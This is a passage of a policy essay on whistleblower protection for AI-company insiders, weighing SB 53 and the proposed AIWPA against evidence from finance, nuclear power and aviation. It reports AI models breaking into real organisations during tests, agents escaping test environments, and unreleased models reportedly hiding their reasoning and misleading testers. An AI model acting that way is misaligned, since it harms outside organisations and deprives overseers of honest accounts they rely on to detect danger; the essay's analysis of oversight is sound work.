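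OpenAI's delays went beyond Australia. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) says that the company kept at least one incident quiet for weeks, until outside investigators found it. It also cites a congressman's complaint that OpenAI refused to tell members of Congress about other incidents when they asked. Altman's explanation was "We have not been as fast as we would have liked." If a company refuses to answer questions from Congress, its employees may be the only other people who can answer them.

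An insider at Anthropic would have had less to report. On 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly, according to the Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The earliest incident was in April, more than three months before the announcement. The New York Times article reprinted by DT Next says that such attacks by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models happened without the companies' knowledge.

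If that is right, nobody knew about the problem for most of the three months, and protection from retaliation would have made no difference. An engineer might have spotted that the tests were wrongly set up, but she would normally have fixed them. She would have had a reason to take it elsewhere only if someone had raised the fault and a manager had told her to leave it. No insider's report is known to have prompted the disclosure.

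However, the disclosure came soon after OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both announced break-ins by their own models. The publicity may well have led them to search their records, so an early report at one company could help prevent harm at others. If the public had learned in June that OpenAI's agents were escaping from their tests, Anthropic might have found its own mistake before July.

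### Warnings about theft and control

Human attackers could also steal a powerful model and use it themselves. Staff at OpenAI had worried about this since before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, employees told senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. Anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

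Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. In August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company invests heavily in protecting itself and that its recent actions show the programme is working.

An outside report would have had a better chance here than a warning about misbehaving agents, because poor control over who can read a company's code is an ordinary security problem. Government experts have dealt with such problems for decades and would not have needed to settle any dispute about AI. The report would also fall under the AIWPA's clause on security vulnerabilities, which does not require showing a danger.

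Warnings about losing control of a model are harder to act on. In November 2026 more than two dozen sources told Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of which had hidden how they reached their answers or given testers misleading explanations. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* summarises the claims, which outsiders cannot check. If the claims are accurate, insiders will also find danger harder to notice, because they rely partly on the model's explanations of its reasoning.

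The warnings quickly reached a large audience. Several Democrats in Congress called for more oversight, and some of the insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Nobody in Congress could order that, so the decisions remained with the companies, which said they were prepared to slow down. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training a new model by at least six weeks. It is unknown whether the leaks to Axios influenced him.

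### Biological weapons

With biological weapons, the weakest step is recognising the danger, because the insider sees only part of it.

An employee of an AI company can see what the company does. She may know that it skipped a planned test, that it loosened a filter because customers complained about refusals, or that a manager left a worrying result out of a summary for the board. Such conduct leaves traces in emails and test records, which an investigator can check without being an expert on viruses.

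An employee who tests a model can't see who will use it or why. A student and a would-be attacker might type the same question. Staff who review suspicious accounts know more about individual users, but they see only what those users type. They can't tell whether someone has a laboratory, the necessary materials, or the practical skill to follow the instructions. An alarming answer may therefore lead to nothing, and an attacker may be missing only a detail that looks routine.

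The companies' own experts are unsure how dangerous their models are. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), OpenAI treated the model as "High" in biology, its label for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to make novel chemical or biological weapons. The two companies define their categories differently, and a careful employee at either one could disagree with its reading of the results.

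A randomised trial gives some idea of how large the uncertainty is. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked 153 people with little laboratory experience to attempt a series of laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. One group had access to AI models, and the other had only the internet.

Only 5.2% of the group with AI (about four people) and 6.6% of the group without it (about five) completed the core sequence. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have made people a quarter less successful or more than twice as successful.

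The trial shows that impressive answers don't translate directly into success in the laboratory, but it doesn't prove that the models are safe. The sample was small for such a rare outcome, the participants were novices, and the models dated from mid-2025. Those of late 2026 are much more capable. An employer's lawyer could cite the trial against a tester, whose own lawyer could reply that the upper end of the range is frightening enough.

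An insider will therefore usually do better to report conduct than a prediction. If the tester in the earlier example reports that the model could cause a pandemic, experts may argue over it indefinitely. If she reports that the company told the public it had tested the final version when it had tested only an earlier one, an official can confirm that in a day. If the company promised the test in its safety framework, she is also describing a breach of SB 53, which is safer for her to report.

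Reports about biological risks allow more time to act than reports about escaped agents, because even a capable attacker would probably need weeks or months of laboratory work. Meanwhile the company could strengthen its filters or withdraw the model, as long as it runs the model on its own computers. If it has published the model's weights for anyone to download, it can't take them back, and copies without safeguards will keep circulating, so a report about such a model has to arrive before the release.

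### Hospitals, banks and power grids

People who have never worked for an AI company may be the first to notice failures in critical sectors. Hugging Face's own staff discovered the intrusion there while OpenAI knew nothing about it. The same could happen at any organisation that relies on AI built by someone else. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 78% of organisations use AI tools.

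Hospitals have already had a failure of this kind, with a much simpler system than today's frontier models. Many American hospitals used a product that predicted which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) compared its predictions with outcomes in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The system missed 67% of the patients who had sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

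A nurse on one ward could not easily have discovered this, because she would have seen only some missed cases and many false alerts, which staff learn to expect from any warning system. Researchers needed thousands of records to see the pattern. The weak step in hospitals may therefore be noticing a fault, and the remedy is systematic checking. Once someone recognises a fault, the hospital can quickly switch the product off.

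Banks and trading firms face a different problem, since their systems can do great damage before anyone has time to report it. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the company more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later found that an internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened. The firm had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The software was not AI, but an AI trading system could fail just as fast. Only a warning about the firm's software testing, made days or weeks earlier, would have had a real chance of preventing the loss.

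The law treats these workers very unevenly:

- A bank employee already has a danger clause. Section 33 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act protects staff of insured banks who tell a federal banking agency or the attorney general about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, as well as violations of law. It doesn't mention AI and doesn't need to. A trading firm that is not an insured bank falls outside it.
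- A hospital employee depends largely on her state. In California, section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code protects staff who complain about unsafe patient care to the hospital, to the body that accredits it, or to a government agency.
- A grid operator's employee has no federal whistleblower statute of her own unless she works in nuclear power. If an AI system that forecasts demand starts making dangerous errors, she can use general state law to report a breach of the mandatory reliability standards. If the errors break no rule, she needs to work in a state such as New York or Illinois.

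SB 53 would help none of the three workers, because none works for a frontier developer. The Bloomberg Government article also objects that the law's damage threshold excludes most of the harm AI is likely to do. The AIWPA's broad definition of an employer could cover all three workers, which would help the grid worker in particular.

None of these laws clearly covers the most useful report a hospital employee could make about a faulty product, which is a report to its developer. Her hospital can protect its own patients by switching the product off, but hundreds of other hospitals may go on using it, and the developer could warn them all within hours. The developer is a private company that doesn't employ her, and neither California's hospital law nor the AIWPA lists it among the people she may safely tell. She would have to inform a regulator and wait for the regulator to contact the developer.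 Congress could shorten this process by protecting reports made directly to the developer.

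## Evidence from finance, nuclear power and aviation

SB 53's protections have been in force for less than a year and the AIWPA has never been law, so nobody can yet measure the effects of either. Supporters therefore point to other industries. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin writes that the AIWPA's forerunners include AIR21, a 2000 aviation law, and the protections for nuclear workers that Congress added to the Energy Reorganization Act in 1978.

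A whistleblower law could bring in many worthless reports, or good reports that don't change how companies behave. It therefore helps to ask separately whether protections bring more reports, whether those reports expose real problems, and whether misconduct then falls.

### Whether protections bring more reports

The most direct evidence comes from workplace safety. *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* (Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines how far fear of dismissal keeps employees quiet. Nobody can observe that fear directly, so the study uses sharp increases in unemployment benefits. When benefits rise, a worker who loses her job for complaining loses less money, so complaints should increase if fear of losing pay was keeping people quiet.

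In data on individual American workplaces, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos found that employees made more safety complaints to the regulator after large increases in unemployment benefits. The increase in complaints was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. That pattern is hard to explain unless fear of retaliation had kept some employees from complaining earlier.

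Another version of the paper, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9%. This is the closest thing to a forecast of what a retaliation ban might achieve, but it is rough, and the published paper's abstract omits it. The estimate extrapolates from unemployment benefits, which only partly offset the loss of a job, to complete protection against losing one, which no law guarantees. Benefits also arrive soon after a dismissal, whereas a legal claim may take years and may fail.

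A protection also won't encourage employees to speak up if they don't know it exists. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes, or doubt that anyone will investigate a tip.

### Whether reports expose real problems

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also found that violations and penalties rose after the additional complaints, so the new complaints were not all baseless. We can't tell from this what share of them were correct, because more complaints lead to more inspections, and inspectors who visit more workplaces will find more violations. The federal workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), depends heavily on such tips. Employees trigger more than half of its inspections, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Racial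 Disparities Affect the Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2025).

Advocates of AI protections more often cite fraud. Ganz and Koch's figures for fraud detection, 40% by whistleblowers and 16.5% by internal audits, almost certainly come from a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for people who investigate fraud. In ACFE's *Report to the Nations on Occupational Fraud and Abuse* (2016), tips were the first sign of fraud in 39.1% of cases and internal audits in 16.5%. The 2018 edition is a weaker match because its internal audit figure was 15%.

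However, a tip is not the same as a whistleblower's report. Employees provided only 51.5% of the tips in the 2016 survey, and many of the rest came from customers and suppliers. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of cases that came to light through an employee's tip:

0.391 × 0.515 ≈ 0.20

So employees' tips exposed about 20% of the frauds, half the figure that advocates quote. Some of the 14% of tips that were anonymous may also have come from employees, so the true share could be a little higher. The newer *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) has similar figures: tips exposed 43% of frauds, and employees provided 52% of those tips, or about 22% of cases. Employees' tips still compare well with internal audits, but the gap is much narrower than the one between 40% and 16.5%.

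One larger problem with using the figures for AI is that they leave out frauds nobody discovered. The ACFE asked fraud examiners about 2,410 cases they had investigated between January 2014 and October 2015. The survey therefore shows how known frauds came to light, but not what share of all fraud employees expose.

The survey also covers occupational fraud, in which people steal from or otherwise cheat the organisation they work for. An employee who reports a colleague's false expense claims usually helps her employer. A tester who tells an agency that her company has released a dangerous model exposes the company itself, which gives it far more reason to punish her. Only 7.4% of the tips in the 2016 survey went first to the police or a regulator, and most of the others went to supervisors, executives and investigators inside the organisation. The survey also did not compare places with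 and without legal protection, so it does not measure the effect of that protection.

Organisations with reporting hotlines detected 47.3% of their frauds through tips, compared with 28.2% for those without. A hotline may well bring in tips, but organisations that install one also tend to be larger and to have other controls.

Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports made through hotlines at more than 1,000 listed American firms. They wanted to know whether a high number of reports means that a company has more problems or that it is better at hearing about them.

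*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives the two researchers' main estimates, based on an earlier draft that covered just over 900 firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in how actively staff used internal reporting systems, a fairly large difference between firms, was associated with 6.9% fewer lawsuits over the next three years and 20.4% less paid in settlements. The researchers found no evidence that more active use was associated with more reports to regulators.

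These results suggest that managers often act on what employees tell them, which supports SB 53's requirement for internal channels. But they are only correlations. A well-run company may both encourage reports and treat people properly, so the hotline may only be a sign of good management. The data also came from NAVEX Global, which sells reporting systems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Lawsuits are also an imperfect measure of harm, particularly for AI, where the people a model endangers may not know whom to sue.

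### Whether misconduct falls

The SEC's whistleblower programme, which began in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, is the best-studied attempt to deter corporate misconduct. It protects whistleblowers and pays them 10% to 30% of the money collected when a case brings sanctions of more than $1 million. Its effect is hard to isolate because almost every listed American company came under it at the same time. If accounting fraud fell after 2011, the economic recovery or another part of Dodd-Frank might have been the reason.

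*Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares companies that faced paid whistleblowers for the first time under Dodd-Frank with companies that already faced them before 2011. Some states already had False Claims Acts, which reward people for exposing fraud against the state. If such a state's pension fund owned shares in a company that falsified its accounts, a whistleblower could argue that the company had defrauded the state. Dodd-Frank therefore changed less for companies whose shares were held by these pension funds, so Berger and Lee used them as the comparison group.

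The estimated probability of fraud fell by 12% to 22% in the newly exposed companies relative to the others, depending on the statistical model. In their summary, Berger and Lee combine the midpoint, 17%, with another team's estimate that 11.2% of large listed companies are committing fraud at any time. That would mean the programme kept about 1.9% of large companies from committing fraud.

The main weakness is that Berger and Lee could not observe fraud itself, so they used the F-score, a formula that estimates the likelihood of manipulation from a company's published accounts. A company could lower its score by becoming more cautious or by hiding its manipulation better. They also did not assess the programme's costs.

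*Whistleblower Provisions of Dodd-Frank Deter Aggressive Financial Reporting* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research by Wiedman and Zhu, who used a different method and reached a similar conclusion. They examined abnormal accruals at a large sample of listed American companies from 2006 to 2014. Accruals are amounts a company records before cash changes hands, such as sales on credit. Unusually large ones can be a sign that managers are making results look better or worse than they are. Abnormal accruals were about 11% lower after the programme began.

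A before-and-after comparison that spans the financial crisis is weak evidence on its own, so Wiedman and Zhu added several checks. Health-care companies, which already faced paid whistleblowers under the federal False Claims Act, showed no significant fall in abnormal accruals. American companies improved more than Canadian ones. Among 224 companies whose internal reporting programmes had been rated just before 2011, those with poorer programmes improved more. Each result suggests that the whistleblower programme caused the improvement, although abnormal accruals are often legal and may have innocent explanations.

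Wiedman also worked on an earlier study of the companies that lobbied against the SEC's rules to defend their own compliance systems. Those systems were significantly weaker than the ones at companies that had not lobbied, and put less emphasis on employee reporting. The lobbying companies' objection may still have been right in principle, but the systems they wanted to protect were weaker than they claimed.

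Both Dodd-Frank studies test protections and rewards together, so neither shows what protections do without money. SB 53 and the AIWPA offer no rewards. Berger and Lee found that the state laws deterred more fraud where whistleblowers stood to earn more, and Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that larger rewards brought more lawsuits, so the money probably accounts for some of the effect.

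*Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) is the closest test of protection alone. American employers can normally dismiss people for any reason. From the 1970s, state courts began to recognise a "public policy exception", which let employees sue if they were fired for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation after an injury. Fifteen states had the exception by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Because states adopted it at different times, Johnson and colleagues could compare how injuries changed in states that had just adopted it and in states that had not.

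Workplace injuries and illnesses fell by 11% to 13% after a state adopted the exception. The fall appeared the following year and lasted several years. The national fatal injury rate dropped 41% between 1980 and 1994, and the exception explains about 14% of that drop, or nearly six percentage points. Employers also complied better with safety rules, which suggests they were fixing hazards and not just discouraging people from recording injuries.

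The results for state statutes were less encouraging. Statutes protecting whistleblowers may have reduced injuries, but the estimates changed with the method. Statutes protecting people who claimed compensation had no detectable effect on average. Statutes had more effect where employers faced larger penalties. Breaking the court-made rule could be very expensive because it allowed punitive damages, which are extra money meant to punish the employer.

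This study, which first appeared as a draft, cannot fully separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from that of protecting workers who claim compensation, because the same exception came to protect both. It also does not show that a new AI law would cut harm by a tenth. Most states already have the public policy exception, so AI insiders may already get part of its benefit, even though they are unsure whether a court would apply it to a danger that breaks no law. Few AI researchers belong to a union, and the reduction in injuries was much larger among unionised employers, perhaps because unions told workers about their rights and helped them make claims.

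But the finding about penalties matters for how legislators write these laws. SB 53's maximum fine of $10,000 for retaliation looks much more like one of the weak statutes than the court-made rule, unless lawsuits under it turn out to be costly. The AIWPA's double back pay would be somewhat stronger.

### Nuclear power and the Millstone case

Nuclear workers have one of the oldest whistleblower laws for a single industry. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects employees of nuclear plant operators and their contractors, as well as staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. An employee may report a suspected violation of nuclear safety law to her employer or the government, refuse to take part in it if she explains why, or testify about it. If her employer retaliates, she has 180 days to complain to the Labor Department. If the department has not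 decided the case within a year, she can take it to federal court.

The original law did not make clear whether it protected workers who reported problems only inside their company. In 1984 one federal appeals court held that it protected a nuclear quality inspector who had done so, and another court held the opposite. Congress settled the matter in 1992 by explicitly protecting internal reports. AI insiders may face the same dispute, because testers at AI companies, much like nuclear quality inspectors, report dangers to their managers as part of their job. Ganz and Koch call such reports "duty speech" and want AI laws to protect them explicitly, so that no employer can argue that a report is unprotected because the tester was merely doing her job.

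Section 211 covers retaliation against workers. The NRC handles the underlying safety concern through a separate process that anyone can use. A worker can call the agency or speak to one of the inspectors it stations at every operating plant. A panel of NRC staff decides how serious the allegation is and whether to send inspectors, open an investigation, or ask the plant's operator to look into it and report back. The NRC tries to keep the worker's identity secret and tells her what it found. It can fine the operator or order a plant to shut down. The law also bars the agency from delaying action on a serious hazard just because the worker has a retaliation case pending.

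At the Millstone nuclear station in Connecticut, this system both failed and succeeded. When a reactor is refuelled, workers move hot, radioactive fuel into a pool of water to cool. In 1992 George Galatis, a senior engineer at the company that ran the station, discovered that workers at one reactor routinely moved all of its fuel far too soon after shutdown. The licence required them to wait 250 hours, but they had sometimes started after about 65. If the cooling system had failed, the pool might have overheated.

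Galatis pressed his managers for well over a year and then went to the NRC in early 1994. Its staff had known about the practice for years without treating it as a violation. In August 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the agency to act. The reactor shut down for refuelling that November and never ran again. Time magazine put Galatis's story on its cover in March 1996, and by the end of that month all three Millstone reactors were out of service. The NRC would not let them restart without a vote of its commissioners. It later fined the company $2.1 million and asked operators across the country to confirm that their plants matched their licences.

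The warning took more than three years to work, although Galatis was an expert, the law protected him, and he was complaining to a specialist regulator with the power to close the plant. Publicity and an outside group seem to have mattered a good deal. No accident occurred, so nobody can say whether he prevented one. But he could point to a number in the licence and to records showing that the plant had ignored it, so he did not have to win an argument about how likely an accident was.

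### Aviation's two systems

Aviation has one law for people who report wrongdoing and a quite different programme for people who report mistakes, including their own.

The first is AIR21, whose procedure the AIWPA would borrow. It protects employees of airlines and their contractors who report, to their employer or the government, what they reasonably believe are breaches of federal air safety rules. Congress explicitly extended it to employees of aircraft manufacturers in 2020, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people. The Labor Department investigates the retaliation and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has the aviation expertise, investigates the safety problem, a division also used in nuclear power.

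The other system began after a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic instruction. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

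The FAA then set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System so that people could report near misses without fear. Pilots at first hesitated to confess errors to the agency that could take away their licences, so since 1976 the space agency NASA has received the reports instead. It works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or crew member sends NASA an account of what happened.
2. Analysts read it and may telephone the reporter for details.
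3. NASA removes names and other identifying details, and returns the identification slip to the reporter as proof that she filed.
4. If the problem is urgent, NASA alerts the FAA and others who can fix it. Many of the anonymous accounts go into a public database.

The programme now typically receives about 100,000 reports a year. NASA, which has no power over airlines, usually doesn't verify the accounts, so the database cannot show how common a problem is. Commercial flying has become far safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and navigation have also improved, so nobody can say how much of the gain came from the reports.

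The programme's protection is narrower than the immunity people often describe. The FAA will still record a violation it learns of from another source, and will waive the fine or licence suspension only if the reporter meets several conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent, must not have involved a crime or an accident, and must not suggest that she is unfit to fly. She must have filed within ten days, and the FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

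The waiver does not bind employers, so an airline that worked out who had filed a report could still discipline her. Many airlines fill this gap with Aviation Safety Action Programs, agreements with the FAA and often a union, under which the company promises not to punish staff for most honest mistakes they report.

### How often retaliation complaints succeed

Legal protection deters retaliation only if whistleblowers who suffer it have some chance of winning their cases. OSHA handles complaints under the nuclear, aviation and Sarbanes-Oxley laws, among many others, and would probably handle those under the AIWPA too. Complaints must be filed within 30 to 180 days, depending on the law, according to Mondaq's *Whistleblower retaliation enforcement trends legal protections and emerging risks for employers*.

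Few complainants win outright. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that whistleblowers got a favourable outcome in 21% of the cases that OSHA completed in the 2007 financial year, nearly all of them through settlements. The Labor Department's more recent figures are broadly similar. Investigators formally uphold about 2% of complaints and dismiss around half. Roughly a fifth to a quarter end in settlements, and in most of the remaining cases the worker withdraws.

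The pandemic strained the system. The National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers, analyzed 1,744 complaints of COVID-related retaliation from April 2020 onwards, according to Fortune's *Workers are getting fired and penalized for reporting COVID safety violations* (2020). By that August, according to the project, OSHA had dismissed or closed more than half without a full investigation and resolved about 2%. The analysis covered only a few months, and many of the cases were still open. Most of the complaints also fell under the general workplace safety law, which is weaker than the AIWPA would be because it gives workers no right to sue on their own.

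Some workers settle, whether for nearly everything they wanted or for a small sum, and others complain too late or under a law that doesn't cover them, so these figures do not show that 98% of complainants are wrong or that OSHA fails 98% of them. But a lawyer will tell an insider who asks about her chances that a formal finding in her favour is unlikely and may take a long time. An OSHA news release from October 2024 reports that a judge ordered the railway company CSX to reinstate two employees and pay $453,000. The company had dismissed them after they raised safety concerns in 2017.

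If an AI tester had to wait seven years to get her job back, most of the models she might have warned about would be obsolete by then. This makes the AIWPA's right to go to court after 180 days, and SB 53's temporary injunctions, more valuable than they might seem. An AI engineer can also usually afford a better lawyer than a railway worker can, which should improve her chances in a settlement.

### Whether the evidence carries over to AI

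There is fairly good evidence that people report more when retaliation would harm them less, and some evidence that companies behave better as a result. But this evidence comes from industries with features that frontier AI often lacks.

| | Corporate fraud | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a report usually describes | False accounts or theft, already illegal | A breach of a licence or safety rule | A broken rule, a mistake or a near miss | A skipped test or false claim, sometimes a forecast of harm |
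| Who receives it outside the company | The SEC and prosecutors | NRC engineers, some based at the plant | FAA inspectors, or NASA analysts | Mostly general agencies, with few AI specialists |
| What the recipient can do | Fine the company or take it to court | Order a shutdown | Ground aircraft or revoke licences | Enforce SB 53 or other laws, but not generally halt a model in the US |
| How easily the employer could guess who reported | Depends on how many people handled the accounts | Fairly easily if few engineers worked on the problem | With difficulty, once NASA has removed the details | Often easily, because few people see a given test |

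The first difference matters most for the Dodd-Frank studies. Managers who feared whistleblowers after 2011 knew what counted as fraud and what penalties it carried, and they could respond by correcting their accounts. A manager at an AI company who fears that someone will report a dangerous but legal model has no comparable standard to meet and may face no penalty.

However, some reports about AI closely resemble reports of fraud, such as one showing that a company made a false public claim about which version of a model it had tested. The finance evidence should apply reasonably well to such reports, but very little to an insider's prediction that next year's models will escape human control.

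The Millstone case suggests how the law could move more AI dangers into the first group. Galatis's complaint was easy to check because the licence contained a number. Under SB 53, if a company writes in its safety framework that it will "carefully consider" a model's biological abilities, an insider has nothing to measure its conduct against. If the company instead names a test and the score at which it will stop a release, she could report a breach in a sentence. This improvement has to come from safety rules, because a whistleblower law cannot create the standard.

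The second difference is the expertise and power of the agency that receives reports. Even the NRC, with engineers who spend their careers on reactors, overlooked what was happening at Millstone for years. An agency that has never tested an AI model would probably do worse. The EU's AI Office is more like the NRC, but it hasn't had the job long enough to provide evidence.

Small teams also weaken anonymity, one of the main protections for people who report problems in other industries. Many airline pilots could have written the same report about a confusing approach to a busy airport, and its lesson is still clear after NASA removes the airline and the date. At an AI company, only six people may know that a particular model gave dangerous answers in a particular week. If an agency removes the model's name and the result, the report becomes useless, but if it leaves them in, the company can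 look for the source among those six people.

For such insiders, anonymity can only delay discovery, so their protection depends on how the law treats them once their employer identifies them. The poor record of retaliation complaints is therefore more worrying in AI than in aviation. The unemployment-benefit evidence is also less useful for AI, because benefits replace a much smaller share of an AI researcher's pay, and she may fear losing her equity or her reputation in a small field more than her next few months' income.

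Johnson and colleagues' evidence comes from a wide range of workplaces, so it depends less on any one regulator. But a state can have thousands of workplace injuries a year, enough for researchers to measure whether a new rule made a difference. Nobody will be able to measure whether a whistleblower law has reduced the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic from, say, one in a hundred to one in two hundred. Researchers could only measure more frequent events, such as skipped tests, security breaches and late incident reports, and then judge how much those contribute to the rarer disasters.

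Aviation's near-miss programme may transfer to AI better than its whistleblower law. The programme exists for events like the break-ins of 2026, where an early account from one company could have warned the rest, as United's account could have warned TWA. A neutral body could collect these accounts from engineers, remove the company's name where possible, and send the lesson to every developer.

Pilots file safety reports partly because the FAA, which licenses them, can promise to waive a penalty. AI engineers need no licence, so no agency has a penalty to waive, and the punishment they fear comes from their employer. A programme for AI would therefore need something like the airlines' agreements, in which companies promise not to discipline people for honest reports, and a law against retaliation to cover companies that break that promise.

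## Confidentiality: trade secrets, security and dangerous technical detail

Companies often object that whistleblowers will spread their secrets. AI companies have secrets that could do a lot of damage if the wrong people learned them, but an insider can usually describe a danger without revealing those secrets. The strength of the objection depends on what the secret is and who hears it.

### Who is harmed when a secret escapes

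Commercial secrets include training methods, customer lists and release plans. If one leaks, the company and its investors lose the most. The public may lose too, because companies have less reason to pay for research that rivals can copy. LawAI warns that if a law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could obtain a competitor's methods, or even model weights, by hiring away employees who had access to them.

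Security secrets include a model's weights and the details of how the company guards them. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. A description of an unfixed weakness shows an intruder where to get in. A theft harms the company first, and it might also harm anyone the thief then attacks.

Hazardous information is technical detail that could help someone cause harm, such as a model's instructions for making a pathogen or the prompts that produce them. If this information spread, people with no connection to the company could die, even though the company itself might lose very little.

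Some secrets fall into more than one category. A training method that makes models much more capable is commercially valuable, and a hostile government might also want it for military use.

| Secret | Risk in a report to an agency | Risk in a report to Congress | Risk in a report to the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | Low, since officials can go to prison for revealing it | Moderate, since members can make it public | High if the reporter prints it, though many stories don't need it |
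| Security | Low if the agency stores the report safely | Low in private, high in an open hearing | High until the company repairs the weakness |
| Hazardous | Depends on whether the agency has specialists and secure storage | High, and a member almost never needs the detail | Very high, and nobody can undo it |

Reports to Congress put confidential information at more risk than reports to an agency. A federal employee who reveals a company's trade secrets without authority faces up to a year in prison, but the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in legislative proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record.

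Wilson and colleagues think companies exaggerate the danger to trade secrets. They argue that the finding that a model is dangerous may not be a trade secret, even if the company's method of testing it is. They also found few examples of whistleblowers who had harmed a company by revealing its trade secrets. In those examples, the secret was part of the wrongdoing, as at Theranos, whose staff revealed that its blood-testing technology did not work. The scarcity of examples is only modest reassurance, because companies often settle such disputes privately. The distinction between methods and findings is more useful, since an insider can apply it when deciding what to put in a report.

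### The immunity in trade-secret law

Stealing a trade secret can bring up to ten years in prison, but only if the thief intends someone other than the owner to profit and knows the owner will be harmed. An honest whistleblower is unlikely to meet both conditions, so a civil lawsuit is a greater risk for her.

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gave whistleblowers immunity from civil and criminal liability under trade secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). They may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. They may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal, which the public cannot read.

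The immunity has several gaps that matter in AI:

- It covers suspected violations of law, so it may not help someone who reports a dangerous model that breaks no law.
- It covers liability under trade-secret law only. A company could still sue her for breaking a non-disclosure agreement, although a court might refuse to enforce the agreement.
- It covers American officials only. An insider who sent a trade secret to the EU's AI Office could not rely on it.
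- It does not excuse unlawful access, such as getting into files she has no permission to open.

Her employer may also sue her, and she may then have to prove that the immunity applies. In *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016), an insurance company sued an employee who had taken documents and given them to his lawyer. A federal judge in Massachusetts refused to dismiss the case because the court did not yet know what all the documents were or whether the employee meant to use them only to report wrongdoing.

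Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, including contracts with contractors and consultants. According to Whistleblower Network News, the law firm behind the 2024 complaint to the SEC claimed that OpenAI's agreements may also have violated this law. But the penalty for leaving out the notice is mild. If the employer later sues the worker under the federal act, it cannot recover its legal fees or the extra damages for deliberate theft.

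Wilson and colleagues would extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, while still forbidding people to make trade secrets public. This would close the first gap without changing who may hear the secret. The change would still matter if Congress passed the AIWPA, because the bill protects reports of a failure to respond to a danger but does not make that failure illegal. An insider fired for such a report could have a good claim against her employer and still be unsure whether it could sue her over the report.

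### Agreements that discourage reports

Making a contract unenforceable helps an insider only if she knows that it is unenforceable. The SEC's Rule 21F-17 addresses this by punishing the company for the contract itself. Under eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, a company breaks the rule if it enforces, or threatens to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop someone from contacting SEC staff, with an exception for some information covered by lawyer-client confidentiality. If an employee contacts the SEC first, its staff may talk to her without asking the company's lawyers.

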